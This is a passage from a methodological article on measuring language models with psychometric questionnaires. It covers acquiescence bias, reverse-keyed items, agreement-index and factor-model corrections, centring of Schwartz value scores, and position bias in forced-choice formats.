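The same derivation applies if a problem counts as forward-keyed when B is the risky option and reverse-keyed when A is. If B is always the risky option, a model that tends to choose B appears strongly risk-seeking, and differences between models in this tendency give the task a high alpha. If B is the risky option in only half of the problems, the same model takes the risk half the time. It then appears risk-seeking on the forward-keyed problems and risk-averse on the reverse-keyed ones, so alpha can fall below zero.

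On the tasks, as on the questionnaires, consistency fell as balance increased, and alpha was −0.52 on one task. Models therefore don't become more consistent just by making choices instead of describing themselves. On the task that tied the risky option's position to gains and losses, the models' response to losses may also have lowered consistency.

### Reading published reliability figures

Meyer and colleagues argue that researchers need to re-evaluate the reliability figures published for language models. How much a figure has to change depends on how the questionnaire is keyed. If it has no reverse-keyed items, like the PVQ-RR, a high alpha is not evidence of a trait, because a bias also produces a high alpha. On an exactly balanced scale, a directional bias alone makes alpha negative, so a high alpha means that something other than the bias makes the items correlate.

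The best-known high reliability figures come from a nearly balanced questionnaire. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave the IPIP-NEO-300 to 18 models. Each model completed it 1,250 times, once for each combination of 50 short biographical descriptions and 25 variants of the instructions and answer format. Alphas on the five traits were 0.95 to 0.98 for Flan-PaLM 540B, a Google model trained to follow instructions, and 0.95 to 0.97 for GPT-4o.

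A directional bias can't explain these figures. Each trait has about 60 items, 40% to 60% of them reverse-keyed. Under the additive model, even a bias with no noise would produce an alpha of at most about 0.6 on such a scale, so the items must also have moved together in the direction the scoring key requires.

The alphas describe how one model's answers varied with its prompts, so they don't show that the models have stable personalities. Many of the descriptions also gave little information about personality, with details such as a favourite holiday. Some of the shared variation could have come from the 25 prompt variants. If certain wordings led a model to give more flattering answers across all the items, that would raise alpha just as a trait does.

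The base model PaLM 62B had alphas ranging from −0.55 for conscientiousness to 0.67 for agreeableness, yet its McDonald's omega, a measure of reliability based on factor loadings, was 1.00 for all five traits. Serapio-García and colleagues describe the answers as appearing to form distinct factors while being highly inconsistent. A strong directional bias could produce this combination, because the items would correlate strongly but not in the direction of the scoring key. Some software flips items with negative loadings before it calculates omega, which would undo the recoding of reverse-keyed items and count the bias as reliability. This explanation is untested, because Serapio-García and colleagues did not separate trait from bias, but it shows why a high omega is not enough to establish reliability when alpha is low.

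Alpha also depends on the length of the scale. An average correlation of 0.06 between items is close to zero, but it gives an alpha of 0.39 with ten items and 0.79 with 60. The near-zero consistency that Meyer and colleagues found on balanced instruments is compatible with a respectable alpha on a long personality scale, because a small trait signal can still add up over 60 items once the bias cancels out.

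A reliability figure for a language model is hard to interpret without knowing how many items the scale has, what share are reverse-keyed, and whether the respondents were models, personas or repeated runs. The correlation between the forward-keyed half and the recoded reverse-keyed half is more informative than alpha, and any study that used both kinds of items can report it. In the ten-item balanced example it is −0.55, which makes the bias obvious. Factor analyses need larger samples than most of these studies had, especially if each model counts as one respondent. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) have since tested 244 models in *Personality Without Persons?*.

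## Balanced keying and statistical models of agreement

Balanced keying removes a uniform bias from the total score but leaves it in the individual answers and in the correlations between them. Researchers who analyse items as well as totals therefore also need a statistical correction.

*The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* (Soto and John, 2017) describes a 60-item questionnaire in which each of 15 facets has two forward-keyed and two reverse-keyed items. The questionnaire was given to 1,000 internet users and 470 students. In both samples, a principal component analysis of the items gave six large components, one for each of the five traits and one for acquiescence. An analysis of the facet scores gave only five, with none for acquiescence. Among the internet users, the fifth component of the facet scores had an eigenvalue of 1.32 and the sixth had one of 0.56.

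Ignoring the sixth component had little effect on the loadings in these samples. When Soto and John extracted five components from the raw items, every item still loaded most strongly on its own trait. Stronger acquiescence causes more distortion. *Awareness is bliss*, a study of how acquiescence affects exploratory factor analysis, found that strong acquiescence appears as an extra factor in balanced scales. Leaving this factor out distorted the loadings, and so did including it but rotating the factors so that each item loaded mainly on one. Specifying part of the expected loading pattern before rotating avoided the problem. Sühr and colleagues' five-component analysis of language models left out the acquiescence factor, which may have distorted its loadings.

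### An agreement index from opposite pairs

Soto, John and colleagues (2008), in *The Developmental Psychometrics of Big Five Self-Reports*, used a correction that works on individual answers. It requires pairs of items with opposite meanings. The agreement index, *A*, is the respondent's average raw answer to all the items in *P* such pairs:

*A* = Σ(*x*<sub>forward</sub> + *x*<sub>reverse</sub>) / 2*P*

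*A* is therefore the midpoint plus the bias estimate *b̂*. The researcher subtracts *A* from every raw answer and then changes the sign of the result for reverse-keyed items.

Suppose a model has an index of 3.8 and answers 4 to "Start conversations" and 3 to "Keep in the background". Subtracting the index gives +0.2 and −0.8, and reversing the second answer makes it +0.8, so the two average 0.5. Ordinary recoding gives 4 and 3, which average 3.5, also 0.5 above the midpoint. The correction changes individual answers and the scores on unbalanced scales, but not the total on a balanced one.

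More pairs make the index more precise. If noise shifts each answer by about a point, an index based on six pairs will typically be off by about 0.29 points, and one based on 54 pairs by about 0.10.

Soto and colleagues applied the method to people aged 10 to 20, a range in which acquiescence varies most among the youngest. According to Primi and colleagues, the usual five factors did not appear in the 10-year-olds' raw answers but did appear after the correction. A strong bias can therefore hide a real trait structure.

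### What the correction did to Brazilian pupils' scores

Primi and colleagues used 54 pairs of opposite items covering all five areas of their questionnaire. They left out the self-efficacy questions, which are all forward-keyed and would have made the index partly measure the traits. The table shows averages across the five areas, except in the row on open-mindedness. That row uses a congruence coefficient, which is 1 when the loadings match the expected pattern exactly.

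| Measure | Raw answers | Corrected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed scales | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Alpha, forward-keyed scales | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Alpha, reverse-keyed scales | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Congruence of the open-mindedness factor | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Correlation with language test, forward-keyed | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Correlation with language test, reverse-keyed | 0.21 | 0.17 |
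| Correlation with mathematics test, forward-keyed | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Correlation with mathematics test, reverse-keyed | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Primi and colleagues had predicted the changes in the last four rows. Pupils who agree with everything tend to do slightly worse on tests. Acquiescence raises their scores on forward-keyed scales, which makes the link with test results look weaker, and lowers their scores on reverse-keyed scales, which makes it look stronger.

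But the equal correlations after correction largely follow from how the correction is calculated. The index is the average of the same 108 answers that make up the scales. For every pupil, the corrected forward-keyed answers and the corrected reverse-keyed answers have the same total across all five areas, so their average correlations with a test had to be nearly equal.

The same overlap raises the correlation between the two kinds of scales. If researchers corrected a language model's answers one trait at a time, computing the index from a single balanced scale, the two halves of that scale would then correlate at exactly 1, even if the answers were random. With five scales of equal length, random answers would give a correlation of about 0.11, so the overlap explains little of the rise from 0.26 to 0.70.

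A regression on the uncorrected scores provides better evidence that balanced items improve prediction. The five forward-keyed scales explained 4.6% of the differences in language results, and adding the five reverse-keyed scales raised this to 12.9%. For mathematics, the figure rose from 2.4% to 7.4%. Having more items cannot account for the increase, because doubling the number of forward-keyed items would have raised the language figure only to a little over 5%.

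The correction also brought all five factors closer to their expected patterns, with congruence coefficients of at least 0.81. But the five-factor model fit the data less well overall, with its error of fit (RMSEA) rising from 0.05 to 0.08.

### A separate factor for agreement

Researchers can also add acquiescence to the factor model without adjusting the answers. Billiet and McClendon (2000), in *Modeling Acquiescence in Measurement Models for Two Balanced Sets of Items*, proposed a common style factor that affects the items for at least two independent concepts, each measured by a balanced set. With only one concept, a factor shared by all the items could reflect something about the topic, but a factor that also affects unrelated items is more likely to be a style of answering.

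Aichholzer (2014), in *Random intercept EFA of personality scales*, gives a version for exploratory factor analysis. For respondent *i* and item *j*, it is

*x*<sub>*ij*</sub> = τ<sub>*j*</sub> + Σ<sub>*f*</sub> λ<sub>*jf*</sub>η<sub>*if*</sub> + 1·α<sub>*i*</sub> + ε<sub>*ij*</sub>

Here τ is the item's intercept, its average answer if the factors have means of zero. Each η is the respondent's position on a trait factor, and λ is the item's loading on that factor. α is the respondent's acquiescence, and ε is noise. The method is called a random-intercept model because α shifts all of a respondent's answers by the same amount, which in effect adjusts the intercepts for that respondent.

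Unlike the additive model, this equation allows reverse-keyed items to reflect the trait less strongly than forward-keyed ones, and some statements to be harder to agree with than others. It still assumes that acquiescence affects every item equally.

The software can find a unique solution only under certain restrictions. Every raw item's loading on the acquiescence factor is fixed at 1, whichever way the item is keyed, and the software estimates only how much respondents vary on that factor. Acquiescence must also be uncorrelated with the traits and the noise. As with the agreement index, the items must be keyed in both directions.

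Aichholzer tested the model on two Big Five questionnaires in a random sample of German adults. With the model, the match between the loadings and the ideal five-factor pattern rose from 0.78 to 0.84 on the NEO-FFI and from 0.73 to 0.90 on the BFI. Acquiescence accounted for 2.8% and 7.5% of the variance in the answers, respectively, so even a small bias can make the factors noticeably less distinct.

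If a model with an acquiescence factor fits well, that alone does not show that respondents are acquiescent. Soto and John found that, for each BFI-2 trait, a model with one trait factor and an acquiescence factor fitted about as well as one with separate factors for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

The assumption of equal loadings is also debatable. Navarro-Gonzalez, Ferrando and colleagues (2025), in *SIREN*, call it generally unrealistic and offer software that estimates a separate acquiescence loading for each item. Their method has its own demanding condition, that the trait loadings on each factor should add up to zero. If reverse-keyed items reflect the trait less strongly than the other items, the sum is not zero and the estimated acquiescence factor partly measures the trait.

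Savalei and Falk (2014), in *Recovering Substantive Factor Loadings in the Presence of Acquiescence Bias*, compared several methods for scales that measure one trait. The model that gives every item the same acquiescence loading performed best overall and was robust to violations of its assumptions. The more flexible exploratory method worked well only when its assumptions held strictly. Ignoring acquiescence also worked surprisingly well unless the bias was very strong.

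### The costs of reverse-keyed items

All these methods depend on reverse-keyed items, which are difficult to write well. Respondents may overlook negations, and antonyms are seldom exact opposites. For some traits, good antonyms are scarce. Soto and John note that English has many more adjectives for high intellectual and creative interest than for low, which is why the original BFI has eight forward-keyed openness items and only two reverse-keyed ones. Choosing the opposite pairs for the Brazilian questionnaire took three studies and more than 500 candidate items.

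Reverse-keyed items can also be subject to errors that an acquiescence correction does not cover. In *Reversed Item Bias*, Weijters, Baumgartner and Schillewaert list two besides acquiescence: careless responding and confirmation bias, in which a statement brings to mind reasons why it might be true.

Evidence that reverse-keyed items are less valid is harder to interpret. Meyer and colleagues note that researchers often blame differences in item validity when people respond less consistently on more balanced instruments, but that response bias could also contribute. Under the additive model, with a bias share of 12%, which is typical of people, changing from an all-forward scale to a balanced one would lower the average covariance between items by about 12% even if all the items were equally valid.

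The lower validity of reverse-keyed items matters much less when the bias is strong. Suppose the reverse-keyed items on a ten-item scale reflect the trait only half as strongly as the forward-keyed ones. For people with a bias share of 12% and an average correlation of 0.40 between forward-keyed items, the trait accounts for about 77% of the differences in total scores whether the scale is all-forward or balanced. For the language models in the earlier example, with a bias share of 80%, it accounts for 19% on the all-forward scale and 69% on the balanced one. Even mediocre reverse-keyed items are therefore worth including for strongly biased models, though psychologists can reasonably disagree about using them for people.

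### Applying the corrections to language models

An agreement index is easier to use with language models than an acquiescence factor. A researcher can calculate the index for a single model, while fitting the factor requires many respondents who differ from one another. When Sühr and colleagues tried to fit an acquiescence factor, their software found no solution.

Both methods have worked well with people, whose acquiescence bias is usually small. Navarro-Gonzalez and colleagues expect answers to a well-designed questionnaire to depend far more on content than on acquiescence, but Meyer and colleagues found the opposite when they compared language models. The size of the bias matters when it differs between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, because the error left after correction then grows with the bias.

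Suppose acquiescence is 25% stronger than average on forward-keyed items and 25% weaker on reverse-keyed ones. If bias originally accounted for 12% of the differences between people's scores, correction would reduce that share to less than 1%. For models with an original share of 85%, correction would reduce it to about 26%, which is a great improvement but still leaves some bias in the scores.

The index also has to suit the answers it is used to correct. The bias that Meyer and colleagues measured was less stable between questionnaires and behavioural tasks than within either, so an index from a personality questionnaire is a poor basis for correcting choices between gambles. It might work better for another questionnaire, but researchers would need to check, especially if the answer scale is different.

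This is a particular problem for the PVQ-RR, which has no reverse-keyed portraits to calculate an index from. Aichholzer suggests that balanced items could define an acquiescence factor that also corrects unbalanced scales in the same questionnaire. A researcher could try this with the PVQ-RR by adding balanced items on other topics, in the same format and with the same answer scale. The correction would work only if a model's bias were the same for those items as for the value portraits.

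If a model gives the same answer to every item, no correction can recover its trait scores. It scores exactly 3 on every trait of the balanced BFI-2, which a reader could mistake for a moderate personality. Researchers should report such scores as missing. They should also report how much each model's raw answers vary, because a model that gives the same answer to nearly every item will also score close to the midpoint. The answers of a person with moderate traits would usually vary more, since some statements are stronger than others and some describe the opposite side of the trait.

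### Reversing the answer labels on half the items

Meyer and colleagues propose keeping the statements as they are and reversing the answer scale on half the items, so that 1 means strong agreement and 5 means strong disagreement. This proposal has not been tested.

The additive model shows how much of the bias this would remove. Let *a* be a language model's tendency to agree and *p* its preference for high numbers. On the usual scale, both raise agreement, so *b* = *a* + *p*. On the reversed scale, a high number means disagreement, so *b* = *a* − *p*. Reversing the scale on every item changes the size or direction of the bias, but all the items still share it, which makes them correlate. This explains why Meyer and colleagues found the same link between keying and apparent consistency after they reversed the whole scale. Reversing the scale on half the items makes *b* average *a*, which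 removes the preference for high numbers and leaves the tendency to agree.

The table shows a model's scores on a forward-keyed scale when its trait level is 3.4 and its total bias is 0.8 on the usual scale. All answers have been converted so that high numbers mean agreement.

| Source of the bias | Usual labels | Reversed on all items | Reversed on half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for high numbers | 4.2 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
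| Tendency to agree | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.6 from agreement, 0.2 from numbers | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

A researcher could get the same effect by giving the whole questionnaire twice, once with each set of labels, and averaging the two scores. This would also show how much the labels change the answer to each item. People might remember their first answers, but the researcher can ask a model each question in a new conversation.

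Both designs depend on the model responding to the direction of the labels. A model that overlooks the reversal will choose the same number as on the usual scale, and converting that number will reverse its answer. If this happens on every reversed item, the trait cancels out and the model scores 3, just like a model that gives the same answer to every item. Researchers could check for this by including statements with obvious answers, such as "Paris is in France", under both sets of labels.

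## Subtracting each respondent's own average (ipsatization)

Schwartz's value questionnaires have no reverse-keyed portraits for calculating an agreement index, so a respondent's average answer combines acquiescence bias with how much they care about values in general. Value researchers usually subtract this average anyway, a correction they mostly call centring and psychologists call ipsatization.

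### Schwartz's scoring instructions

In a chapter on measuring values for the European Social Survey (2023), Schwartz gives two reasons for the correction. First, people use the answer scale differently. Some rate most values as highly important, some stay near the middle, and some rate only a few values highly. Second, he argues that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, so the relevant measure is a value's importance relative to the person's other values. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (2021), he writes that ratings measure absolute importance and rankings measure relative importance, but that researchers can derive priorities from ratings.

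GESIS documents the procedure for the survey's 21-item version of the PVQ. The researcher first inverts the answers so that 6 means "very much like me", and then calculates

*c*<sub>*v*</sub> = *x*<sub>*v*</sub> − *M*

Here *x*<sub>*v*</sub> is the respondent's average answer to the portraits for value *v*, *M* is their average answer to all the portraits, and *c*<sub>*v*</sub> is the centred score. A positive score means the value matters more to the respondent than values do on average.

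GESIS recommends centred scores for comparing priorities and for correlating values with other variables. It recommends raw scores for factor analysis, reliability and regressions with several values as predictors, which it says themselves correct for differences in scale use. The manual for the 57-item version, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), also specifies which analyses need centring.

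The advice on reliability is risky for language models because Cronbach's alpha does not correct for a bias that all the items share. With the variances from the earlier example (0.2 for the trait, 0.8 for the bias and 0.5 for noise), a value measured by three portraits would have an alpha of 0.86 from raw answers but only about 0.5 from centred ones.

### What the subtraction removes

Under the additive model, a respondent's average answer for value *v* is θ<sub>*v*</sub> + *b*, apart from noise. The average over all the portraits is θ̄ + *b*, where θ̄ is the respondent's true overall level. Centring therefore gives

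*c*<sub>*v*</sub> = (θ<sub>*v*</sub> + *b*) − (θ̄ + *b*) = θ<sub>*v*</sub> − θ̄

The bias is gone, but so is the overall level. The table shows two models that answer portraits for three values.

| | Self-direction | Benevolence | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: true values | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Model A: answers with a bias of 1 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Model B: true values | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Model B: answers with no bias | 5 | 6 | 4 |
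| Centred scores of both models | 0 | +1 | −1 |

Model B holds all three values more strongly, but the answers don't distinguish it from model A. The centred scores still correctly show the order of the values and the distances between them, which are the same in both models.

Centring removes only what shifts every answer equally. Social desirability bias shifts some answers more than others, because some portraits are more flattering to identify with. If it adds 1 point to benevolence, 0.2 to power and 0.6 on average, centring leaves benevolence 0.4 points too high and power 0.4 points too low. Schwartz's chapter cites evidence from Finland and Israel that people who present themselves favourably are no more likely to call values important. That is some reassurance about people, but Salecha and colleagues found that language models can shift their answers to personality items a long way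 in the desirable direction. A model that puts benevolence first and power last may therefore be describing an admirable person, whether or not a researcher centres its scores.

The top of the scale causes another error. If the highest possible answer is 6, a model with true scores of 3, 5 and 6 on three values and an upward bias of 1 would answer 4, 6 and 6. Its two most important values are now tied, and subtracting the average does not separate them.

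### Is the average only bias?

Among people, the average rating probably measures more than a habit of answering. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, suggest that it partly reflects how strongly values guide a person's life. In their sample of 54,673 adults from 29 countries, people with higher averages were more likely to feel positive about themselves (a correlation of 0.24) and to have a sense of direction in life (0.22). The correlation with attending religious services was much weaker (0.07).

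Centring more than halved some of these correlations. The correlation between benevolence and a sense of direction fell from 0.19 to 0.04, and the one for self-direction fell from 0.23 to 0.11. Controlling for the average instead, which Schwartz's chapter describes as the most common correction, gave similar results.

Acquiescence could explain part of this, since some of the well-being questions asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "I am always optimistic about my future". But the average also correlated at 0.14 with people's ratings of their health, which they gave on a scale from "very bad" to "very good" rather than by agreeing with a statement. Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, accept that the average has substantive meaning. They still subtract it because they want to study trade-offs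 among the whole set of values.

The case for discarding the average is stronger for language models than for people. Meyer and colleagues attributed most of the differences between models on personality items to directional bias, but only a small part of the differences between people. If value portraits work similarly, which can't be tested with the PVQ alone, a model's average answer is weak evidence of how much it cares about values.

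### The negative correlations that centring forces

When every value has the same number of portraits, each respondent's centred scores add up to zero. Scores with a fixed total are called ipsative, and some forced-choice questionnaires produce them too. A total that never changes has a variance of zero. For *V* values that each have a variance of σ² and an average correlation of *r* with one another, this means

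*V*σ² + *V*(*V* − 1)*r*σ² = 0

*r* = −1 / (*V* − 1)

With ten equally variable values, the average correlation has to be −1/9, or about −0.11, whatever the respondents are like. With the 19 values of the PVQ-RR it is −0.06, and with the four broad groups into which Schwartz sorts the values it is −0.33. (In the 21-item version, universalism has three portraits and the other values have two, so it is a weighted total that equals zero.)

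Individual correlations can change much more than these averages suggest. If the raw scores have equal variances and every value has the same average correlation *r̄* with the others, then

*r*<sub>centred</sub> = (*r*<sub>raw</sub> − *a*) / (1 − *a*), where *a* = (1 + (*V* − 1)*r̄*) / *V*

In Borg and Bardi's large sample, the average raw correlation between the ten values was 0.27, which makes *a* about 0.34. Centring would reduce the highest raw correlation from 0.57 to 0.35. Two values with a raw correlation of zero would have a correlation of −0.52 after centring, so they would look strongly opposed.

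Which figure is right depends on why the raw correlations are mostly positive. If acquiescence raised them all, the two values really do conflict, and centring removed the bias that had brought their raw correlation up to zero. If some people care more about everything, the raw correlation of zero was accurate, and the −0.52 means only that people who give one value higher priority tend to give the other lower priority.

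Centring the scores also makes their correlations with other variables more negative. Borg and Bardi cite a meta-analysis in which valuing power correlated with agreeableness at −0.25 in studies that did not centre the scores and at −0.57 in studies that did. In their own data, centring changed the correlation between valuing tradition and good health from −0.10 to −0.22. The centred correlation partly reflects the lower ratings that people who value tradition give to other values, such as stimulation, which correlates positively with health, so it doesn't show that they are in markedly worse health.

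### Factor analysis and the circle of values

The centred scores have a fixed total, so any one of the ten can be calculated from the other nine. Statistical methods that need each variable to carry some information of its own therefore don't work, including regressions that use all ten values and the usual maximum-likelihood factor analysis. *Religiosity Decline in Europe*, which put all the values into one statistical model, kept the raw scores for this reason. Dropping one value makes the calculation possible but doesn't remove the negative correlations that centring forces among the rest.

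Centring also removes the largest component of the raw scores. Across Borg and Bardi's six samples, the first principal component accounted for 27% to 46% of the variance, and people's scores on it correlated with their average ratings at 0.98 or higher. They quote Schwartz's view that this first factor represents scale use or acquiescence, and that the circle of values appears in the second and third factors. For language models, the first component is worth examining before it is removed, because if it dominates the raw scores and every value loads on it positively, the models differ mainly in how readily they identify with any portrait.

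The circle itself is less sensitive to centring. Researchers usually look for it with multidimensional scaling, which plots the values as points on a map, with highly correlated values close together. The common version uses only the rank order of the correlations. The formula above lowers all the correlations without changing their order, so under its assumptions the map would stay the same.

Real data do not meet those assumptions exactly, but Borg and Bardi found the circle in all six samples with both raw and centred scores. Centring mainly made the circle rounder. When they forced the points onto a perfect circle, the misfit in the largest sample fell from 0.101 with raw scores to 0.045 with centred ones. Without that constraint, centred scores fitted slightly worse than raw scores in every sample.

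The forced negative correlations cannot by themselves produce the order of values in Schwartz's circle. If a group of models differed only in bias and noise, centring would leave every pair of values with a correlation of about −1/9, and no value would have closer neighbours than any other. A flat map cannot show ten equally distant points, and scaling programs tend to spread such points out in rings. A round map is therefore weak evidence for the theory. Finding the values in the predicted order, with self-direction next to stimulation and opposite conformity, would be much better evidence.

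Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, which analysed the wording of the PVQ-RR instead of anyone's answers. They used embeddings, long lists of numbers that language models compute to represent a text's meaning. The embeddings of the portraits all resembled one another, so conflicting values did not show the negative correlations that the theory predicts. The negative correlations appeared when they subtracted the average embedding of all the portraits.

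This is ipsatization with each position in the list treated as a respondent, so some negative correlations were bound to appear. But the arithmetic does not determine which values are opposed. The corrected similarities accounted for 55% of the variance in the corresponding human data, and this agreement is the evidence that the embeddings contain information about how values relate.

### Comparing levels across models

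Suppose a model answers 5 ("like me") to the portraits for power and 6 to those for nine other values. Its average is 5.9, so its centred score for power is −0.9. A second model that answers 1 ("not like me at all") for power and 2 for everything else also gets a centred score of −0.9 for power, although only the first rated itself as similar to people who want power. Researchers therefore can't tell from centred scores alone whether a model endorses power at all.

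After centring, a change in the answers for one value changes the scores of all the others. If a developer retrains a model and only its answers for power change, falling from 4 to 1, its average over ten values falls by 0.3 and the other nine centred scores rise by 0.3. Someone comparing the two versions might conclude that the new one endorses benevolence more strongly, although its answers about benevolence haven't changed.

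Comparing raw scores is also risky. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) tested the PVQ-RR on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups and did not expect it to meet the strictest form of measurement invariance, which is required for comparing average scores. They expected only a weaker form, which is enough to compare how groups order their values and how values relate to other variables. If comparisons of raw scores between groups of people are doubtful, comparisons between a person and a language model are at least as doubtful.

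A high average doesn't prove acquiescence either, because an average above the middle of the scale is normal. Four of the six answer options express some similarity to the person in the portrait, and two express dissimilarity. Schwartz and Cieciuch explain that the questionnaire makes finer distinctions at the similar end because people tend to think it desirable to call values important.

Borg and Bardi also tried to keep the overall level without letting it obscure the priorities. They used unfolding, which places people and values in the same space. With raw scores, it needed three dimensions. The values formed a nearly flat circle, and a person's distance from the circle's plane correlated strongly with their average rating (between −0.76 and −0.87). The same method could separate the priorities of many models or personas from their overall levels, but it would not show how much of each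 level was bias.

### Centring in studies of models' values

Researchers who give the PVQ to language models treat a model's average rating in different ways. In *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, Segerer (2025) gave the 40-item version to Gemini 2.0, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 and analysed the raw ratings. The table compares this approach with two others.

| Study | Questionnaire | Scores | Effect of centring |
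|---|---|---|---|
| Rozen and colleagues | PVQ-RR, six models | Centred for rankings | None on rankings, but large on correlations |
| *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* | PVQ-40 and PVQ-21, eight models | Raw averages | None on rankings within a model |
| Segerer | PVQ-40, three models | Raw ratings in a regression | Removes differences in overall level between models |

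Centring subtracts the same number from every value score in a completed questionnaire, so it cannot change their order. Rozen and colleagues found that many combinations of model and prompt ranked the values much as people do, with rank correlations above 0.8, and they would have found the same rankings without centring. A uniform bias doesn't change the order either, so a ranking within one model needs no correction for it.

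Correlations between values are different, because they depend on how the overall level varies from one completed questionnaire to the next. Rozen and colleagues describe centring for the rankings but not for the correlations, so they probably used raw scores there. For Gemma 2 27B at a temperature of zero, they could not calculate some correlations because certain values received the same score every time. Centred scores would usually have varied even then, because they change whenever the answers to other portraits change. If the scores were raw, a tendency of some personas to agree more than others would have raised all the correlations, though it should have affected the maps that Rozen and colleagues drew from them much less.

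In Segerer's study, ChatGPT gave the highest average ratings on all four groups of values, and DeepSeek gave the lowest on most of them. A difference in directional bias would produce this pattern, so the pattern is poor evidence that ChatGPT holds stronger values. Segerer's regression partly deals with this by including a term for each model's general tendency to give high ratings. It has no other term for ChatGPT, so it assumes that ChatGPT and Gemini have the same priorities and can't test whether they do.

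For DeepSeek, the regression also has separate terms for two groups of values. DeepSeek rated power and achievement low even compared with its ratings of other values, which a uniform bias would not explain, though the estimate is imprecise (95% interval from −5.28 to −0.10). Segerer attributes the result to DeepSeek often replying that, as an AI, it has no personal goals or ambitions. If so, the low ratings reflect a refusal to answer as a person would, and centring would make DeepSeek's other values look more important than its answers to their portraits indicate.

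### When a model gives nearly the same answer throughout

A model that answers 6 to every portrait and one that always answers 1 both get a centred score of zero on every value. Researchers can easily spot this, but a model that gives the same answer to all but one or two portraits is more likely to mislead them.

Suppose a model answers 55 of the 57 portraits in the PVQ-RR with a 5. It gives a 6 to a portrait about caring for people one is close to and a 4 to a portrait about having power over others. Its average is 5, so benevolence-caring gets a centred score of +0.33, power-dominance gets −0.33, and the other 17 values get zero. If people rank these two values first and last, the model's ranking has a correlation of 0.53 with the human ranking, even though only two of its answers differ from the rest. If the model also gave a 6 to one portrait for the value people rank second and a 4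 to one for the value they rank second to last, the correlation would be 0.71.

Some ways of processing the scores hide how small such differences are. Witte and colleagues assign people to value types by correlating their centred scores with an ideal ranking for each type, and they count any correlation of at least 0.50 as a match. Correlation ignores the size of the differences, so a model whose value scores differ by a tenth of a point can match a type as closely as one whose scores differ by three points.

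Dividing each respondent's centred scores by the standard deviation of that respondent's answers makes the problem worse. In his chapter, Schwartz warns that this kind of standardisation multiplies the effect of errors in individual answers. In the example with two unusual answers, the standard deviation is only 0.19, so the division would raise the benevolence-caring score from +0.33 to +1.8.

Researchers can check whether small differences are meaningful by measuring the same priorities twice. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* compares models' value rankings on the 40-item and 21-item versions of the PVQ and reports an average correlation of 0.74, ranging from 0.42 for GPT-OSS-20B to 0.94 for Gemma 3 27B. The low figures could mean that some models barely distinguish between values, or that two or three portraits per value are too few to measure each one reliably.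 Publishing each model's raw average and the spread of its answers alongside the centred scores would help readers tell these explanations apart.

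## Forced choice between statements

Forced choice shows the respondent two or more statements and asks which fits best. Centring corrects ratings after a model has given them, whereas forced choice removes the agreement scale, so the respondent can't lean towards one end of it. But the format introduces a different bias, and its scores have the same main weakness as centred scores.

### Why a tendency to agree cancels out

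Suppose an unbiased model would rate "Make friends easily" at 4.0 and "Get chores done right away" at 3.4. A tendency to agree that adds 0.8 to both raises the ratings to 4.8 and 4.2, but the difference between them is still 0.6. If *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are the unbiased ratings,

(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *b*) − (*x*<sub>2</sub> + *b*) = *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>

A respondent who chooses by comparing the two statements therefore makes the same choice whatever the value of *b*. Forced choice doesn't require reverse-keyed items, and it avoids the limits of the rating scale, because a model that would rate both statements at 5 still has to pick one.

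Forced choice cancels only the bias that the two statements share. If acquiescence adds 1.0 to one statement and 0.6 to the other, the first has a 0.4 advantage from bias alone. Social desirability bias favours the more flattering statement, so test makers try to pair statements that are equally flattering.

### A preference for one position

One of the statements has to come first, and language models often favour options in a certain position or with a certain letter. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports on 27 runs in which models chose between two texts, such as product descriptions. Models chose the first text between 11% and 92% of the time, depending on the run, and in the median run the choice depended on the order for 40% of the items. Some of these models are old, and judging texts is a different task from describing oneself, but a bias of that size would invalidate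 a personality test.

Let *d* be how much better the left statement fits than the right one in the original order, and *p* the model's preference for the left side. The model chooses the left statement if *d* + *p* is positive. After the researcher swaps the statements, the model chooses the one now on the left if −*d* + *p* is positive. With *d* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.2, it chooses the same statement both times. With *d* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.9, it chooses the left side both times, so its two answers contradict each other.

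Swapping the statements exposes a position preference, just as reverse-keyed items expose acquiescence. If the answers are graded, half the difference between the two answers estimates *d* and half their sum estimates *p*. A plain choice gives less information, because if a model picks the left side both times, we learn only that *p* is larger than *d*.

Matching two statements to keep the model from picking the more flattering one can make position bias worse. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that position bias mainly affects choices between options the model values almost equally. The model has one less reason to prefer either of two equally flattering statements, so position may affect more of its answers.

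Researchers usually present each pair in both orders and average the results. This balances the preference, but *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) shows that it can also hide it. Won, Jang and Kim gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean, with options labelled A and B, and collected 20 answers in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times. Each option was labelled B in half of the prompts, so each got exactly 50% of the choices, the same average an undecided model would have produced.

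Won and colleagues recommend also reporting how often a model gives mostly the same letter in both orders. A model that answered at random would do this on about 34% of the dilemmas. Opus did it on 61%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash on all 18, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 50%, which is not clearly above chance with so few dilemmas. When the researchers switched to the developers' APIs and turned reasoning on, the share fell to 22% for both Opus and DeepSeek. Both had looked neutral about values largely because they were answering by letter.

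### Simple scoring and its fixed totals

The oldest way to score a forced-choice test is to count points. In *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020) describe the scoring rules for a pair of statements that measure two different traits.

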